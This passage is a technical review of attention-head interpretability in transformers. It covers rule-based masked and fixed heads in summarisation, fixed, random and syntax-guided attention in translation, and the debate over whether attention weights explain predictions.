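$$\text{GR}(P,h) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i=1}^{|x|}\sum_{j=1}^{|x|}\alpha_{i,j}^{(x,h)}\cdot \mathbb{1}_{P(x_i,x_j)}$$

Here X is the set of texts, |x| is the number of tokens in text x, and α is the attention weight that token i gives to token j. The last factor is 1 if the pair satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise. Since each token's weights sum to one, the result is the average share of a token's attention that falls on pairs satisfying the rule.

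The three-token text "photo shows photo" illustrates the measure. In the head worked out earlier, the first "photo" had weights of 0.47, 0.06 and 0.47. That head ignores position, so the second "photo" has the same weights if its query is the same. Each "photo" therefore places about 0.94 of its attention on pairs that satisfy the same-word rule. "Shows" occurs only once, so it contributes nothing. Dividing the total of 1.87 by the three tokens gives a global relevance of about 0.62.

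Li and colleagues write that they consider only tokens that appear at least twice. If that also applies to the denominator, the total is divided by two instead of three, and the head scores 0.94. The printed formula gives the lower score, and under it no head could score above 0.67 on this text, because a third of the tokens never repeat. This ceiling is the same for every head, so same-word scores can still be compared between heads, but a same-word score of 0.6 isn't equivalent to a same-sentence score of 0.6.

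A more serious weakness is that a token counts as a match for itself. A head in which every token attends only to its own position never attends to another occurrence of a word, yet on "photo shows photo" it would score 0.67 by the printed formula, higher than the real same-word head. Without self-matches, the same-word head's score drops to 0.31, or to 0.47 over repeated tokens only. The score alone can't establish that a head attends to repeats, but the "photo" example from T3-Vis suggests that at least one of the BERTSum heads does, since most of the attention there went to other occurrences of the word.

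Some rules are also easier to satisfy by chance than others. In a 512-token article of 20 equally long sentences, a head that spreads its attention evenly scores 0.05 on the same-sentence rule but only about 0.002 on the previous-token rule. To account for this, Li and colleagues compute the mean and standard deviation of each rule's global relevance over all heads, and keep the rule if at least one head is more than three standard deviations above the mean.

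This threshold favours rules that few heads follow. In any set of numbers, at most one in ten can lie three or more standard deviations above the mean, so at most 14 of BERTSum's 144 heads can meet the threshold. Suppose 20 heads gave 90 percent of their attention to pairs satisfying some rule, and the other heads gave 10 percent. Each of the 20 would be only about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the rule would fail even though it described those heads well. A rule can also pass with a low score. If nearly all heads score close to 0.02, a head at 0.08 may meet the threshold even though 92 percent of its attention goes to pairs that don't satisfy the rule.

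All the rules in the table passed for both tasks, and they appeared in over half of the important heads. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned BERTSum three times with different random seeds and compared the attention weights. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, was 0.01, which suggests that attention weights vary little between fine-tuning runs. But all three models started from the same pretrained BERT, so the comparison doesn't show whether a BERT pretrained again from scratch would develop the same heads.

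Global relevance measures how well a rule fits the weights, but doesn't show that the model needs the rule. Kadem and Zheng treat observations of this kind as a good source of hypotheses, which researchers then have to confirm by intervening in the model. Ranking the heads by importance partly addresses this, because it links the rule to heads that affect the loss. Researchers could test BERTSum itself by replacing one head's weights with the rule and checking whether the summaries stay the same. Li and colleagues instead tested whether other heads that have to follow the rule make a model better.

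### Forcing a head to follow a rule

Li and colleagues used masking for rules that allow many tokens. The head computes its scores from queries and keys as usual, and a matrix M then blocks every pair that breaks the rule:

$$\text{MaskAttn}(Q,K,V,X) = \text{softmax}\left(M^{(P)}(X) + QK^{T}\right)V$$

An entry of M is 0 for a permitted pair and minus infinity, or a very large negative number, for any other. For the same-word rule and the text "photo shows photo", it is

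$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\infty & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -\infty & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first "photo" had scaled scores of 2, 0 and 2. The mask turns these into 2, minus infinity and 2, so the attention weights change from 0.47, 0.06 and 0.47 to 0.5, 0 and 0.5. The mask blocks nothing in the middle row, because Li and colleagues lift the restriction for words that occur only once in a document, as "shows" does. The mask also leaves the diagonal open, so each "photo" can attend entirely to itself.

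For the neighbour rules, they discarded the queries and keys and wrote the weights in directly. With the previous-token rule, the matrix for the same text is

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The token "shows" attends only to the first "photo", and the second "photo" attends only to "shows". The first token has no predecessor, so its row is empty.

The published formula for this method contains what looks like a slip. It reads

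$$\text{FixAttn}(V,X) = \text{softmax}\left(F^{(P)}(X)\right)V$$

with F a matrix of zeros and ones. But softmax does not leave zeros and ones as they are. In a row of 512 tokens with a single 1, the chosen token would get a weight of e/(e + 511), or about 0.5 percent, and each of the others about 0.2 percent. Such a head would average nearly the whole document and have almost no pattern. Li and colleagues describe each row as a one-hot vector, a single 1 among zeros, and write that fixing has the same effect as a mask. They evidently mean that the chosen token receives all of the attention, which requires either leaving out the softmax or putting minus infinity in place of the zeros.

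Both methods can reduce the computation a model needs. A 512-token article has 262,144 pairs of tokens. A previous-token head uses 511 of them, and a same-sentence head uses about 13,000 if the article has 20 equally long sentences. A fixed head always saves computation because it computes no scores. A masked head does so only if the software skips the blocked pairs, rather than following the formula as written and computing all of QKᵀ before adding the mask.

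Training can also encourage a pattern without enforcing it. *Guiding Attention for Self-Supervised Learning with Transformers* (2020) added a term to the loss that pushes heads towards preset patterns, taken from published observations of trained models. The researchers had noticed that 40 percent of the heads in a pretrained BERT simply attend to separators, and reasoned that a model should not need a long training run to learn such simple patterns. Their models learned faster, did better on later tasks and were less sensitive to training settings. Li and colleagues say that, to the best of their knowledge, they were the first to try combining attention analysis with pattern injection, but the 2020 study shows that this claim is too broad. Their more specific contribution is to have people examine a model trained for the task at hand and test each pattern before building it in. Their method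 also gives a reader a stronger guarantee, because a mask prevents a head from drifting away from its pattern, as it may when the loss only encourages that pattern.

### What the rules did for performance

The main experiment used small transformers with six layers of eight heads and no pretraining. In every layer, Li and colleagues assigned one head to each of the same-word, same-sentence, previous-token and next-token rules and left the other four heads free, without trying to match the layers where each pattern appears in BERT. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, on a scale up to 100. The score rose from 40.50 to 41.42 on CNN/DM and from 45.86 to 47.11 on NYT-50, a set of New York Times articles not used to find the rules. Models with 12 heads per layer, four of them with patterns, improved by similar amounts.

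For comparison, BERTSum scores 42.33 on CNN/DM and 48.37 on NYT-50. It has twice as many layers as the small transformer and benefits from BERT's pretraining. On both datasets, adding a few rules that a person can state in a sentence closed about half the gap between the small transformer and BERTSum.

An earlier version of Li and colleagues' December 2022 paper also compares the patterned model with TinyBERT, a small model trained to imitate BERT's attention weights, layer outputs and predictions. With the same number of layers and heads, and with BERT's embeddings, the patterned model scored 41.49 on CNN/DM and TinyBERT scored 41.43, so the written rules did as well there as copying BERT's attention weights. On NYT-50, TinyBERT scored higher, 47.76 to 47.02. Li and colleagues suspect that the extra information from BERT helped it handle long-distance connections.

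They also tried every combination of the rules. The table gives the change relative to the same model without patterns. The middle column is for results with trigram blocking, a filter that skips a sentence if it shares any three-word sequence with a sentence already in the summary.

| Rules built in | CNN/DM, ROUGE-1 | CNN/DM with trigram blocking, ROUGE-1 | WikiSection, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (score) | 40.50 | 41.07 | 0.671 |
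| Same word | +0.03 | +0.67 | +0.051 |
| Same sentence | +0.05 | +0.20 | 0.000 |
| Neighbours | −0.16 | −0.13 | −0.002 |
| Same word and same sentence | +0.84 | +0.84 | +0.047 |
| Same word and neighbours | +0.07 | +0.46 | +0.050 |
| Same sentence and neighbours | −0.01 | +0.27 | −0.004 |
| All | +0.92 | +0.86 | +0.056 |

Without trigram blocking, the same-word and same-sentence rules add almost nothing separately but 0.84 together. Li and colleagues suggest that the pair lets the model estimate how often a sentence's words occur in the document, and so favour sentences full of frequent words. That would resemble TF-IDF, an older technique that scores words by how often they occur in a document and how rare they are elsewhere. The explanation is plausible, but harder to accept given that the same-word rule alone achieves most of the gain with trigram blocking. Perhaps a model with only this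 rule picks sentences that repeat each other, and trigram blocking removes the repetition. No experiment has tested either explanation. Li and colleagues say they don't know why the neighbour rules hurt performance alone but help slightly when added to the other two.

In topic segmentation, the same-word rule accounts for nearly the entire gain, and the other rules add almost nothing without it. This makes sense because a text that moves to a new topic usually stops using the old topic's words. A head that links each word to its other occurrences can detect whether the two sides of a boundary share vocabulary.

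The gains were smaller when the model already had BERT's pretraining. Li and colleagues left BERTSum's own heads in place and added a projected attention layer beside each of its 12 layers. Each added layer has four heads, works on a compressed version of each token's vector, and adds its result to the main layer's output. Adding these layers without patterns changed the CNN/DM score from 42.33 to 42.34, while adding them with one rule in each of the four heads raised it to 42.58. This is a well-designed control because the two models differ only in the rules. On NYT-50, the score rose from 48.37 to 48.56 with the plain layers and to 48.74 with the rules, so the layers alone accounted for about half of the improvement. The rules' advantage of 0.24 points, compared with 0.92 for the small transformer, is consistent with BERT having already learned these patterns.

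Li and colleagues summarise their experiments as showing considerable improvements in accuracy and efficiency, but in one of them accuracy fell. They tested a model that used BERT's embeddings and had a rule in every head on Wiki-727K, a segmentation dataset of 727,000 Wikipedia articles on all subjects. F1 fell from 0.511 to 0.473, a loss of more than 7 percent. If the aim is a readable model, this is the kind one would most want to succeed, because it has no free attention heads. In a model with rules in only some heads, the other heads can handle whatever the rules don't cover.

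Another group's results support the idea that rules read from one model can help a different one. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) reports heads in trained transformers that attend to the word that followed earlier occurrences of the last n words. At the end of "photo shows photo", such a head with n = 1 would attend to "shows". Building these heads into a new transformer with 340 million parameters lowered its perplexity on ordinary text by 6.7 percent. In gated linear attention, an alternative to the standard transformer, a set of heads with different values of n reduced perplexity four times as much as heads with n = 1 alone. The experiment aimed to improve prediction and did not examine whether people understood the resulting models any better. But it shows that the approach also works in models that generate text, and at a larger scale than the six-layer summarisers.

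### Whether the new model is more interpretable

Li and colleagues argue that their patterned models are more interpretable as well as more accurate. They rely on a framework proposed by Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, which judges an interpretation by three criteria:

- *Predictive accuracy* is how well the model fits the data. If the fit is poor, whatever people learn from the model is unlikely to be true of the world.
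- *Descriptive accuracy* is how well the interpretation captures the relationships that the model has learned. It is close to what Jacovi and Goldberg call faithfulness.
- *Relevancy* is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into the problem they care about. A doctor diagnosing one patient needs different information from an engineer checking an image classifier for racial discrimination.

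Murdoch and colleagues expect interpretability by design to raise descriptive accuracy but possibly reduce predictive accuracy, so they recommend it mainly when the underlying relationship is fairly simple.

Li and colleagues claim improvements in predictive accuracy, descriptive accuracy and relevance. Predictive accuracy improved because task scores went up. They say descriptive accuracy improved because the attention weights now explicitly encode useful relationships between tokens. They consider the patterns relevant because people discovered them and then verified that they matter for the task.

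They make a good case that readable constraints can improve predictive accuracy. Accuracy rose in most of their experiments, across two tasks and several datasets, with Wiki-727K as the exception.

Descriptive accuracy is harder to establish. Li and colleagues support it with head importance scores, which clearly show that their models use the patterned heads. In a 12-head summariser trained on NYT-50, the heads with rules had higher importance scores than the free heads in almost every layer, and the same-sentence head in the last layer scored highest. In the layers added to BERTSum, heads with rules were about 100 times as important as heads in the same position without rules.

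A high importance score doesn't show what a head is used for, however. The new heads were compared with unrestricted heads added to BERTSum, which may be unimportant because they duplicate some of the 144 heads BERT already has. Any restriction that made the new heads different might have raised their importance. Forcing some heads to follow arbitrary rules that permit equally many tokens would help separate the effect of the specific patterns from the effect of being different. This concern is realistic because Li and colleagues cite work in which random attention weights performed about as well as computed ones.

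Their claim of certainty about each patterned head holds more fully for some rules than for others. For the two neighbour heads, a reader can fill in the whole attention table before seeing the model. In the same-sentence head, a word in a 25-word sentence has 25 permitted targets. The head might always attend to the verb or the full stop, and finding this out would require reading the weights again after training. In the same-word head, "photo" may attend to any occurrence of "photo", including itself, and words that occur only once may attend to anything. Only the neighbour heads therefore have weights that are completely known in advance, and on their own they made the summariser slightly worse.

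The heads without rules remain as opaque as before, as do the values and the feed-forward layers, which no rule constrains. The improved BERTSum has 48 heads that follow a rule, alongside BERT's original 144, which do not. If the task requires what the important but unreadable heads do, a new model has to do it somewhere, most likely in its heads without rules. This could explain the drop on Wiki-727K, where the model had no such heads, although a single result isn't enough to confirm it.

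Murdoch and colleagues define relevancy by what an audience learns, but Li and colleagues argue mostly from what the model gains. Nobody outside the project tested whether the patterned models were easier to understand. The T3-Vis paper reports a focus group in which 20 language researchers watched a demonstration of the tool and then discussed it. They liked how it displayed attention in long documents, but they were judging the display rather than a model with built-in rules, and they did not have to predict a model's output or find a fault in it. A newspaper editor who wants to know why a summary left out the fourth sentence would learn very little from being told that one head in each layer links repeated words.

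For researchers who study the task itself, the ablation table is better evidence of relevancy than the importance scores. Each rule has a plain meaning, so adding or removing it tests a statement about the task, while the result of removing an ordinary head is harder to put into words. For example, the segmentation results support the statement "repeated words help to find topic boundaries" in every combination that includes the same-word rule. The evidence from summarisation is weaker, because the effect of the same-word rule changes from 0.03 to 0.67 points when a filter is applied after the model has finished. Murdoch and colleagues warn against interpreting any part of a model that changes under small, reasonable changes to the model or the data. By that standard, it is too early to say what the same-word heads contribute to a summary.

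## Attention written in advance from position, syntax or discourse

Li and colleagues found their rules by inspecting a model they had trained for the task. Other researchers write the attention weights themselves without first inspecting such a model, using what they already know about language or about trained heads in general. Models whose attention weights are the same for every text are a good test of how much a known pattern explains, because a reader knows the weights completely.

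If a model does just as well with fixed attention weights, training might have arrived at the same pattern anyway, and the fixed rule is then a good description of what the head would have done. Or the model might not depend much on which tokens the head attends to, and knowing the pattern then explains very little.

### Fixed positions in translation

Many encoder heads in translation models learn simple positional patterns, and Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, asked whether a model needs to learn them at all. In each of six encoder layers they fixed seven of the eight heads and let the eighth learn as usual. Three of the fixed heads put all their weight on one token: the current, the previous or the next. The other four spread it over the more distant words on the left, those on the right, or the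 whole sentence with an emphasis on its end or its start. The left-context head, for example, gives token j the following weight when it computes the output for token i (counting from 0):

$$\frac{(j+1)^3}{\sum_{k=0}^{i-2}(k+1)^3}\quad\text{for } j\le i-2$$

The sixth token of a sentence attends to the first four with weights of 0.01, 0.08, 0.27 and 0.64. Training still sets the value path of every head, the feed-forward layers and the whole decoder, the half of the model that generates the translation.

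With 2.9 million training sentences, fixing seven heads lowered the BLEU score from 25.02 to 24.63 for English–German and from 30.99 to 30.61 for German–English. Neither difference was statistically significant. Models with one learned head and no fixed heads scored 23.87 and 30.17, so the fixed heads helped.

The fixed patterns improved translation on datasets of 90,000 to 159,000 sentences. The Vietnamese–English score rose from 26.15 to 29.16 BLEU, and the other three language directions gained between 1.2 and 2.1 points. Raganato and colleagues suggest that such patterns are hard to learn from so little data. They saw no degradation with 11.5 million sentences, although their German–English score was 0.6 points lower.

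They then fixed the eighth head, making it attend to the last token, so a reader knows every attention weight in the encoder before seeing a sentence. The scores stayed at 24.64 and 30.56. Li and colleagues' segmentation model did worse without free heads. One likely reason for the difference is that the translation model still had learned attention in its decoder.

You, Sun and Iyyer (2020), in *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, went further and fixed the decoder's attention too. They replaced the query–key computation with a bell curve over positions:

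$$\text{Attn}(i,V)=\mathcal{N}(f(i),\sigma^2)\,V$$

The centre f(i) is the previous, current or next token, depending on the head, and the standard deviation σ is always 1. A head centred on the previous token gives that token a weight of 0.40, the tokens on either side of it 0.24 each, and the tokens two positions from it 0.054 each.

In a translation model, self-attention links tokens within one sentence, and cross-attention links each word of the translation to the source sentence. To set cross-attention in advance, You and colleagues multiplied a word's position in the translation by the average ratio of source length to translation length, and centred the curve at the resulting position in the source sentence. They also tried a model whose only cross-attention was one learned head in the last decoder layer. The table gives BLEU scores for four of their eight experiments.

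| Dataset | All attention learned | Self-attention fixed | All attention fixed | Self-attention fixed, one learned cross-attention head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, small | 30.0 | 30.3 | 21.1 | 28.2 |
| English–Romanian | 33.0 | 32.9 | 25.5 | 30.4 |
| English–German, large | 26.8 | 26.3 | 21.7 | 23.5 |
| English–French | 40.3 | 39.1 | 35.6 | 37.1 |

Fixing self-attention lowers scores very little, though the loss reaches 1.2 points on English–French, the largest dataset. Fixing cross-attention as well lowers scores by between 4.7 and 10.3 points across all eight experiments. This is expected because the source word that matters next depends on both languages' word order, and position gives only a rough guess. One learned head recovers 80 percent of the loss on the small English–German dataset, but only about a third on the two largest datasets.

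You et al. suspected that the feed-forward layers were making up for the flexibility lost by fixing self-attention, so they removed those layers from models with four encoder and four decoder layers. This lowered BLEU by 1.8 when self-attention was learned and by 3.2 when it was fixed. The fixed model's attention is easier to read, but the model relies more on feed-forward layers, which nobody can read.

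Average scores can also miss some of the harm. In You and colleagues' models, fixed attention made subject–verb agreement worse as the distance between subject and verb grew. Raganato and colleagues, who fixed attention only in the encoder, found no such effect with six decoder layers. They also found that switching off the one learned encoder head lowered accuracy on a test of ambiguous words from 0.834 to 0.816, and concluded that this head specialises in meaning. That may be right, but they switched it off in a model that had been trained with it. Their model with eight fixed heads would have provided a fairer test, but they didn't use it for this.

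### Random weights and the tasks they fail

*Synthesizer* (Tay, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) tried attention weights that, unlike position-based ones, don't start from a guess about what matters. In one version, each head has a table R of random numbers, one for each pair of positions, and computes softmax(R)V for every text. In another, called dense, the model predicts each token's row of weights from that token's vector, without comparing it to other tokens.

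| Self-attention weights | English–German, BLEU | English–French, BLEU | Language modelling, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (queries and keys) | 27.67 | 41.57 | 38.21 |
| Dense | 27.43 | 41.39 | 40.88 |
| Random table, then trained | 27.27 | 41.12 | 40.60 |
| Random table, never trained | 23.89 | 38.31 | 50.52 |

The "random" attention that Tay et al. call competitive uses a table of weights that starts with random values and is then trained. The weights do not depend on the text, but training adapts them to the task. In language modelling, these tables came to concentrate on nearby tokens, much as ordinary heads do. An untrained table performs clearly worse, so it matters which positions a head attends to. Experiments by You et al. also suggest that a model needs some mixing of tokens, since removing self-attention altogether lowered their English–Romanian translation score from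 33.0 to 27.0.

The trained table did badly on tasks that require comparing two sentences. Accuracy fell from 76.9 to 59.2 percent on a test of whether one text implies another, but only from 92.2 to 91.2 percent on sentiment classification. Tay and colleagues point out that their model receives both sentences as a single text, so self-attention has to compare them. The position of a repeated word changes from text to text, so a fixed table of weights can't link a word to its repetition in the other sentence or express Li and colleagues' same-word rule.

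*Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of random attention. In the Frozen-QK model, the query and key matrices keep their random starting values, but the attention weights still depend on the text because the vectors that these matrices multiply do. In the MixiT model, the attention weights themselves are random and identical for every text. The rest of each model is trained. In one test, the model receives a list of up to 30 key–value pairs followed by one of the keys, and must produce that key's value.

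| Test | Ordinary | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews, accuracy | 90.55% | 90.86% | 92.56% |
| Finding the value for a key, accuracy | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |
| Educational web text, log perplexity | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |

MixiT's perplexity in language modelling is about 2.8 times that of the ordinary model, while Frozen-QK's is only 12 percent higher. Dong and colleagues find MixiT surprisingly close to the ordinary model, but taking the logarithm of perplexity makes the gap look much smaller. Frozen-QK even formed an induction head, so a readable pattern can emerge without training the matrices that compute attention scores. The model can instead adjust the token vectors that go into them.

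A head with fixed weights gives "The bank raised its rates" and "The bank flooded in spring" the same attention weights, so its attention pattern can't explain why a model translates "bank" differently in the two. The difference must come from the values, the feed-forward layers or some attention that still depends on the text. If fixed weights can replace a learned head with almost no loss in performance, the learned head's attention table probably never explained much about any particular output, however sensible it looked.

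The model still depends on this head. When Raganato and colleagues switched off the previous-token head in every encoder layer, their German–English score fell by 3.26 BLEU, compared with 0.78 for the learned head. The rule describes the previous-token head's attention perfectly, but it explains how the model processes sentences in general rather than what it did with a particular sentence.

### A head for syntax

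Syntactic patterns depend on the sentence. A designer can decide in advance that a head should attend to each word's syntactic parent, but the parent still has to be worked out for each sentence. In "I saw the sloth", for example, the parent of "sloth" is "saw".

In *Linguistically-Informed Self-Attention for Semantic Role Labeling*, Strubell, Verga and colleagues (2018) built such a head into a model that labels who did what to whom. They gave one head in one layer the scoring function of a parser, a program that analyses grammar, and added a term to the training loss that rewards the head for attending to the correct parent. The attention weight from "sloth" to "saw" is also the model's estimate of the probability that "saw" is the parent. The other heads and this head's value path learn freely. During training, the later layers receive the correct parse. After training, a user can replace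 the head's attention weights with the output of a better parser without retraining the model.

The model did no better with its own parses than a model without a syntax head, scoring 83.61 F1 against 83.72 on newspaper text. Parses from a stronger parser raised its score to 84.99 on newspaper text and from 71.91 to 74.66 on text from other genres. Hand-corrected parses raised its score on development data from 82.24 to 86.81. The stronger parser helped less when the model had better word vectors from a pretrained network, adding only 0.35 points on newspaper text.

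For interpretability, this is better evidence than the translation results, even though the built-in pattern didn't raise accuracy by itself. Strubell and colleagues changed only the attention weights of one head whose meaning they knew, and the output improved, as expected if the model used that head for syntax. A user who suspects that a wrong parse caused a wrong label can correct the parse and see whether the label changes. Users can't run this test on a previous-token head, because its weights are never wrong.

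### Discourse trees as attention tables

Xiao, Huber and Carenini (2020), in *Do We Really Need That Many Parameters In Transformer For Extractive Summarization?*, took their patterns from the structure of whole documents, using Rhetorical Structure Theory. This theory represents a text as a tree. The leaves are short, clause-like units, and the branches join related units into successively larger parts. The more important of two joined parts is called the nucleus, and the other is its satellite. In "An earthquake struck, according to the agency", the first clause is the nucleus.

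A frozen BERT turns each unit into a vector, and a small transformer then lets the units exchange information before a classifier picks the ones for the summary. Xiao and colleagues replaced this transformer's attention weights with tables computed from the tree in three ways:

- *Dependency tree*: each unit attends only to its parent, with a weight of 1.
- *Constituency tree*: each unit attends to others in proportion to the number of levels of the tree at which both belong to the same part. A unit that shares three levels gets three times the weight of one that shares only the root.
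- *Constituency tree with nuclei*: the same count, except that a shared part counts double if it is a nucleus.

The model still learns its values, feed-forward layers and classifier. On CNN/DM, ordinary attention with eight heads scored 41.02 ROUGE-1, 1.13 points higher than a model whose units attended only to themselves (39.89). The constituency tree scored 40.80, achieving 81 percent of that gain. A fixed random table scored 40.36, or 42 percent of the gain, and the dependency tree scored barely higher at 40.43. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the dependency tree's all-or-nothing weights discard too much.

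So discourse structure helped more than an arbitrary table, though all the scores were within about one ROUGE point of each other. The researchers had also expected the trees to help most when data was scarce. With 1,000 training documents, only the version with nuclei improved results, and only when they gave attention a larger share of the model's parameters.

Unlike positional tables, these let a person see that two clauses exchange information because they belong to the same part of the argument. But the tree comes from an automatic parser, which scored 86.0 F1 on finding the parts and 72.4 on telling nuclei from satellites. The attention table therefore describes the text's structure only as accurately as the parser does, though it still shows exactly where the model took its information from.

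### Letting the model choose between linguistic structures

A designer who has several structures to offer must decide which layers should use which. Li, Murray and Carenini (2023), in *Mixture-of-Linguistic-Experts Adapters for Improving and Interpreting Pre-trained Language Models*, left this choice to training. They froze a pretrained model and added adapters, which are small trainable modules, beside the feed-forward network in each layer. Three of the four modules in a layer use a graph that connects the words of the sentence: a syntactic tree, a semantic graph that links predicates to their arguments, or a simple chain of neighbouring words. The fourth uses no graph. A graph module updates the vector h of word i from its set of neighbours N:

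$$h_i' = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_{r}\sum_{j\in N_i^{r}}\frac{W_r\,h_j}{|N_i|} + W_0\,h_i\right)$$

Here r is either "parent" or "child", and each has its own trained matrix W. These modules work like an attention head that gives equal weight to every neighbour in the graph and none to other words, though they aren't attention heads themselves.

Each module has a gate with a trained score. During the first 1,000 steps, the model adds random noise to the scores and turns them into shares with a softmax, so that training covers different combinations of modules before converging on one. Li, Murray and Carenini treat each final score as the importance of that module's structure in its layer. They keep the highest-scoring module in each layer, discard the others and retrain the model.

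On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, this method averaged 83.60 with BERT, 85.07 with RoBERTa and 87.85 with DeBERTaV3, a later relative of both. The best competing adapter method, with about as many trainable parameters, scored 83.51, 84.88 and 87.72. An ordinary adapter, which has no graph, scored 83.02 with BERT. The linguistic structure may have helped a little, but a random graph with the same number of connections would have been a useful control.

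The gates mostly selected the module without a graph in the lower layers and graph modules in the upper ones, and they selected the semantic graph least often. This differed from the researchers' intuitive, hand-made arrangement, which followed a traditional language-processing pipeline, with word order at the bottom, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. With RoBERTa, the hand-made arrangement scored 91.84 on sentiment and 89.12 on a question-answering test, while the gates' selections scored 94.27 and 92.53. People may therefore know which structures matter but not which layers should use them.

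The gates are a weaker guide to which structure matters in a given upper layer. Their values there kept fluctuating after 1,000 steps, which the researchers take to mean that no module had a clear advantage. So a gate that selects "syntax" in layer 11 doesn't show that semantics would have done much worse.

### Fixed attention in larger models

Recent work on fixed attention mostly aims to save computation, and takes the fixed weights from the model itself. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) replaced the attention of pretrained encoders with constant tables. About 90 percent of these had a diagonal pattern, in which tokens mostly attend to themselves or their neighbours. Sok and colleagues observed something similar in Gemma 3 4B, a newer model that generates text. Most of its heads showed either a first-token sink or a diagonal, and seemed to keep the same pattern whatever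 the input. The researchers judged this by looking at attention maps and did not measure it.

Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, measured it. Halfway through training a language model, they recorded every head's attention on sample texts and picked the heads whose weights varied least. They replaced each of these heads' weights with an average, in a compact form:

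$$P(i,j)=\frac{e^{\alpha(j)+\rho(i-j)}}{Z(i)}\quad\text{for } j\le i$$

The function α gives a preference for each position, ρ gives a preference for each distance, and Z makes the weights sum to one. An attention sink has a high α for the first token, and a previous-token head has a high ρ for a distance of one. Two curves therefore describe all of a head's attention, which makes the pattern very easy to read. The value paths are still trained.

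Fixing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by 0.77 percent in a model with 124 million parameters and by 0.51 percent in one with 1 billion. Fixing half raised it by 2.49 and 2.03 percent. The rest of the model has to adapt to the fixed heads. Fixing a quarter of the smaller model's heads after training, with no further training, raised perplexity by 8.17 percent. In Qwen3-4B, also without further training, fixing 10 percent of heads lowered average accuracy on five tasks by 0.37 percentage points, and fixing more heads lowered it further.

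The choice of heads mattered more than the choice of pattern. Fixing a random 25 percent of heads, instead of the selected ones, nearly doubled the increase in perplexity. But when Li, Tai and colleagues kept the selected heads and gave them random curves for α and ρ, perplexity rose by less than 0.8 percent, compared with 0.66 percent for the heads' own averages in that experiment. The averages had a clearer advantage when half the heads were fixed. Even removing the selected half raised perplexity by only 3.03 percent, compared with 2.50 percent for fixing them. A person could read the curves of the first quarter of heads exactly and learn little about how the model predicts text, because almost any smooth mixing of tokens would have worked.

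The heads that were easiest to fix spread their attention widely and attended less to recent tokens than other heads in the same layers. The remaining heads respond more to the text, and the model needs them. *Deconstructing Attention* (2025) found that models whose attention depends on the text beat models with fixed patterns by about 2 percent on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. But fixing some heads does not necessarily harm retrieval, the task on which MixiT failed. Li, Tai and colleagues trained their smaller models to recall 8 key–value pairs and tested them on 64. The model with a quarter of its heads fixed recalled 54.4 percent correctly, compared with 26 to 29 percent for models with ordinary attention and models with heads removed.

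## Do attention weights explain a prediction?

When researchers fix a head's attention weights and measure the loss in performance, they learn how much a model depends on that head's pattern across many texts. In 2019, several groups asked whether the words with the highest attention weights are the reason for a model's prediction on a single text. Most of them tested recurrent classifiers, which should be the most favorable case for attention as an explanation because no further attention layers come between the weights and the prediction.

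### What Jain and Wallace expected of an explanation

Jain and Wallace illustrate their doubts with a film review that contains the phrase "what a waste of time". Their classifier gives the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and its attention weights are highest on "waste". But they also found weights that are highest on "was" and leave the same model's output at 0.01. Anyone who saw only the second set of weights would think the prediction depended on "was".

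They argue that two things should hold if attention weights explain predictions faithfully:

- The weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters.
- Different weights should produce a different prediction. If they don't, they explain the prediction just as well as the original weights do.

They tested this on seven binary classification tasks, on question answering, and on natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The classification texts included sentences from film reviews (SST), full film reviews (IMDB), news articles (AG News), discussions of hockey and baseball (20 Newsgroups) and hospital discharge summaries (Diabetes and Anemia). Their main encoder was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, so its state for each word can hold information about any other word. They compared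 it with an averaging encoder, which computes each word's state from that word alone.

### Agreement with other measures

Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with two measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word while the attention weights stay fixed. Leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when the word is deleted.

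They compared rankings of the same words using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The rankings agree on 70 percent of pairs at a τ of 0.4 and on 55 percent at 0.1. Where the table gives two values, there is one for each of the task's two classes.

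| Task | LSTM: attention and gradients | LSTM: attention and leave-one-out | Averaging encoder: attention and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| IMDB | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| AG News | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.32 | 0.77, 0.75 |
| Anemia | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.42, 0.44 | 0.81, 0.81 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

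With the LSTM, the attention weights agree only modestly with either measure, and on 20 Newsgroups they agree barely more than by chance. Agreement is much better on every task with the averaging encoder. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent encoder causes the weak agreement. The attention layer weights the encoder's states, each of which may describe the whole text, but a heat map shows those weights over single words.

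On some tasks, a model without a recurrent encoder is almost as accurate as one that has it. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, found that a model that processes each word separately before attention reached 88.3 percent accuracy on IMDB, against 89.5 for an LSTM. On the easiest task in bAbI, a set of questions about very short stories, the two models scored 42.0 and 99.1 percent. A designer could have had more readable weights with little loss of accuracy for sentiment, as Rudin would predict, but not for question answering.

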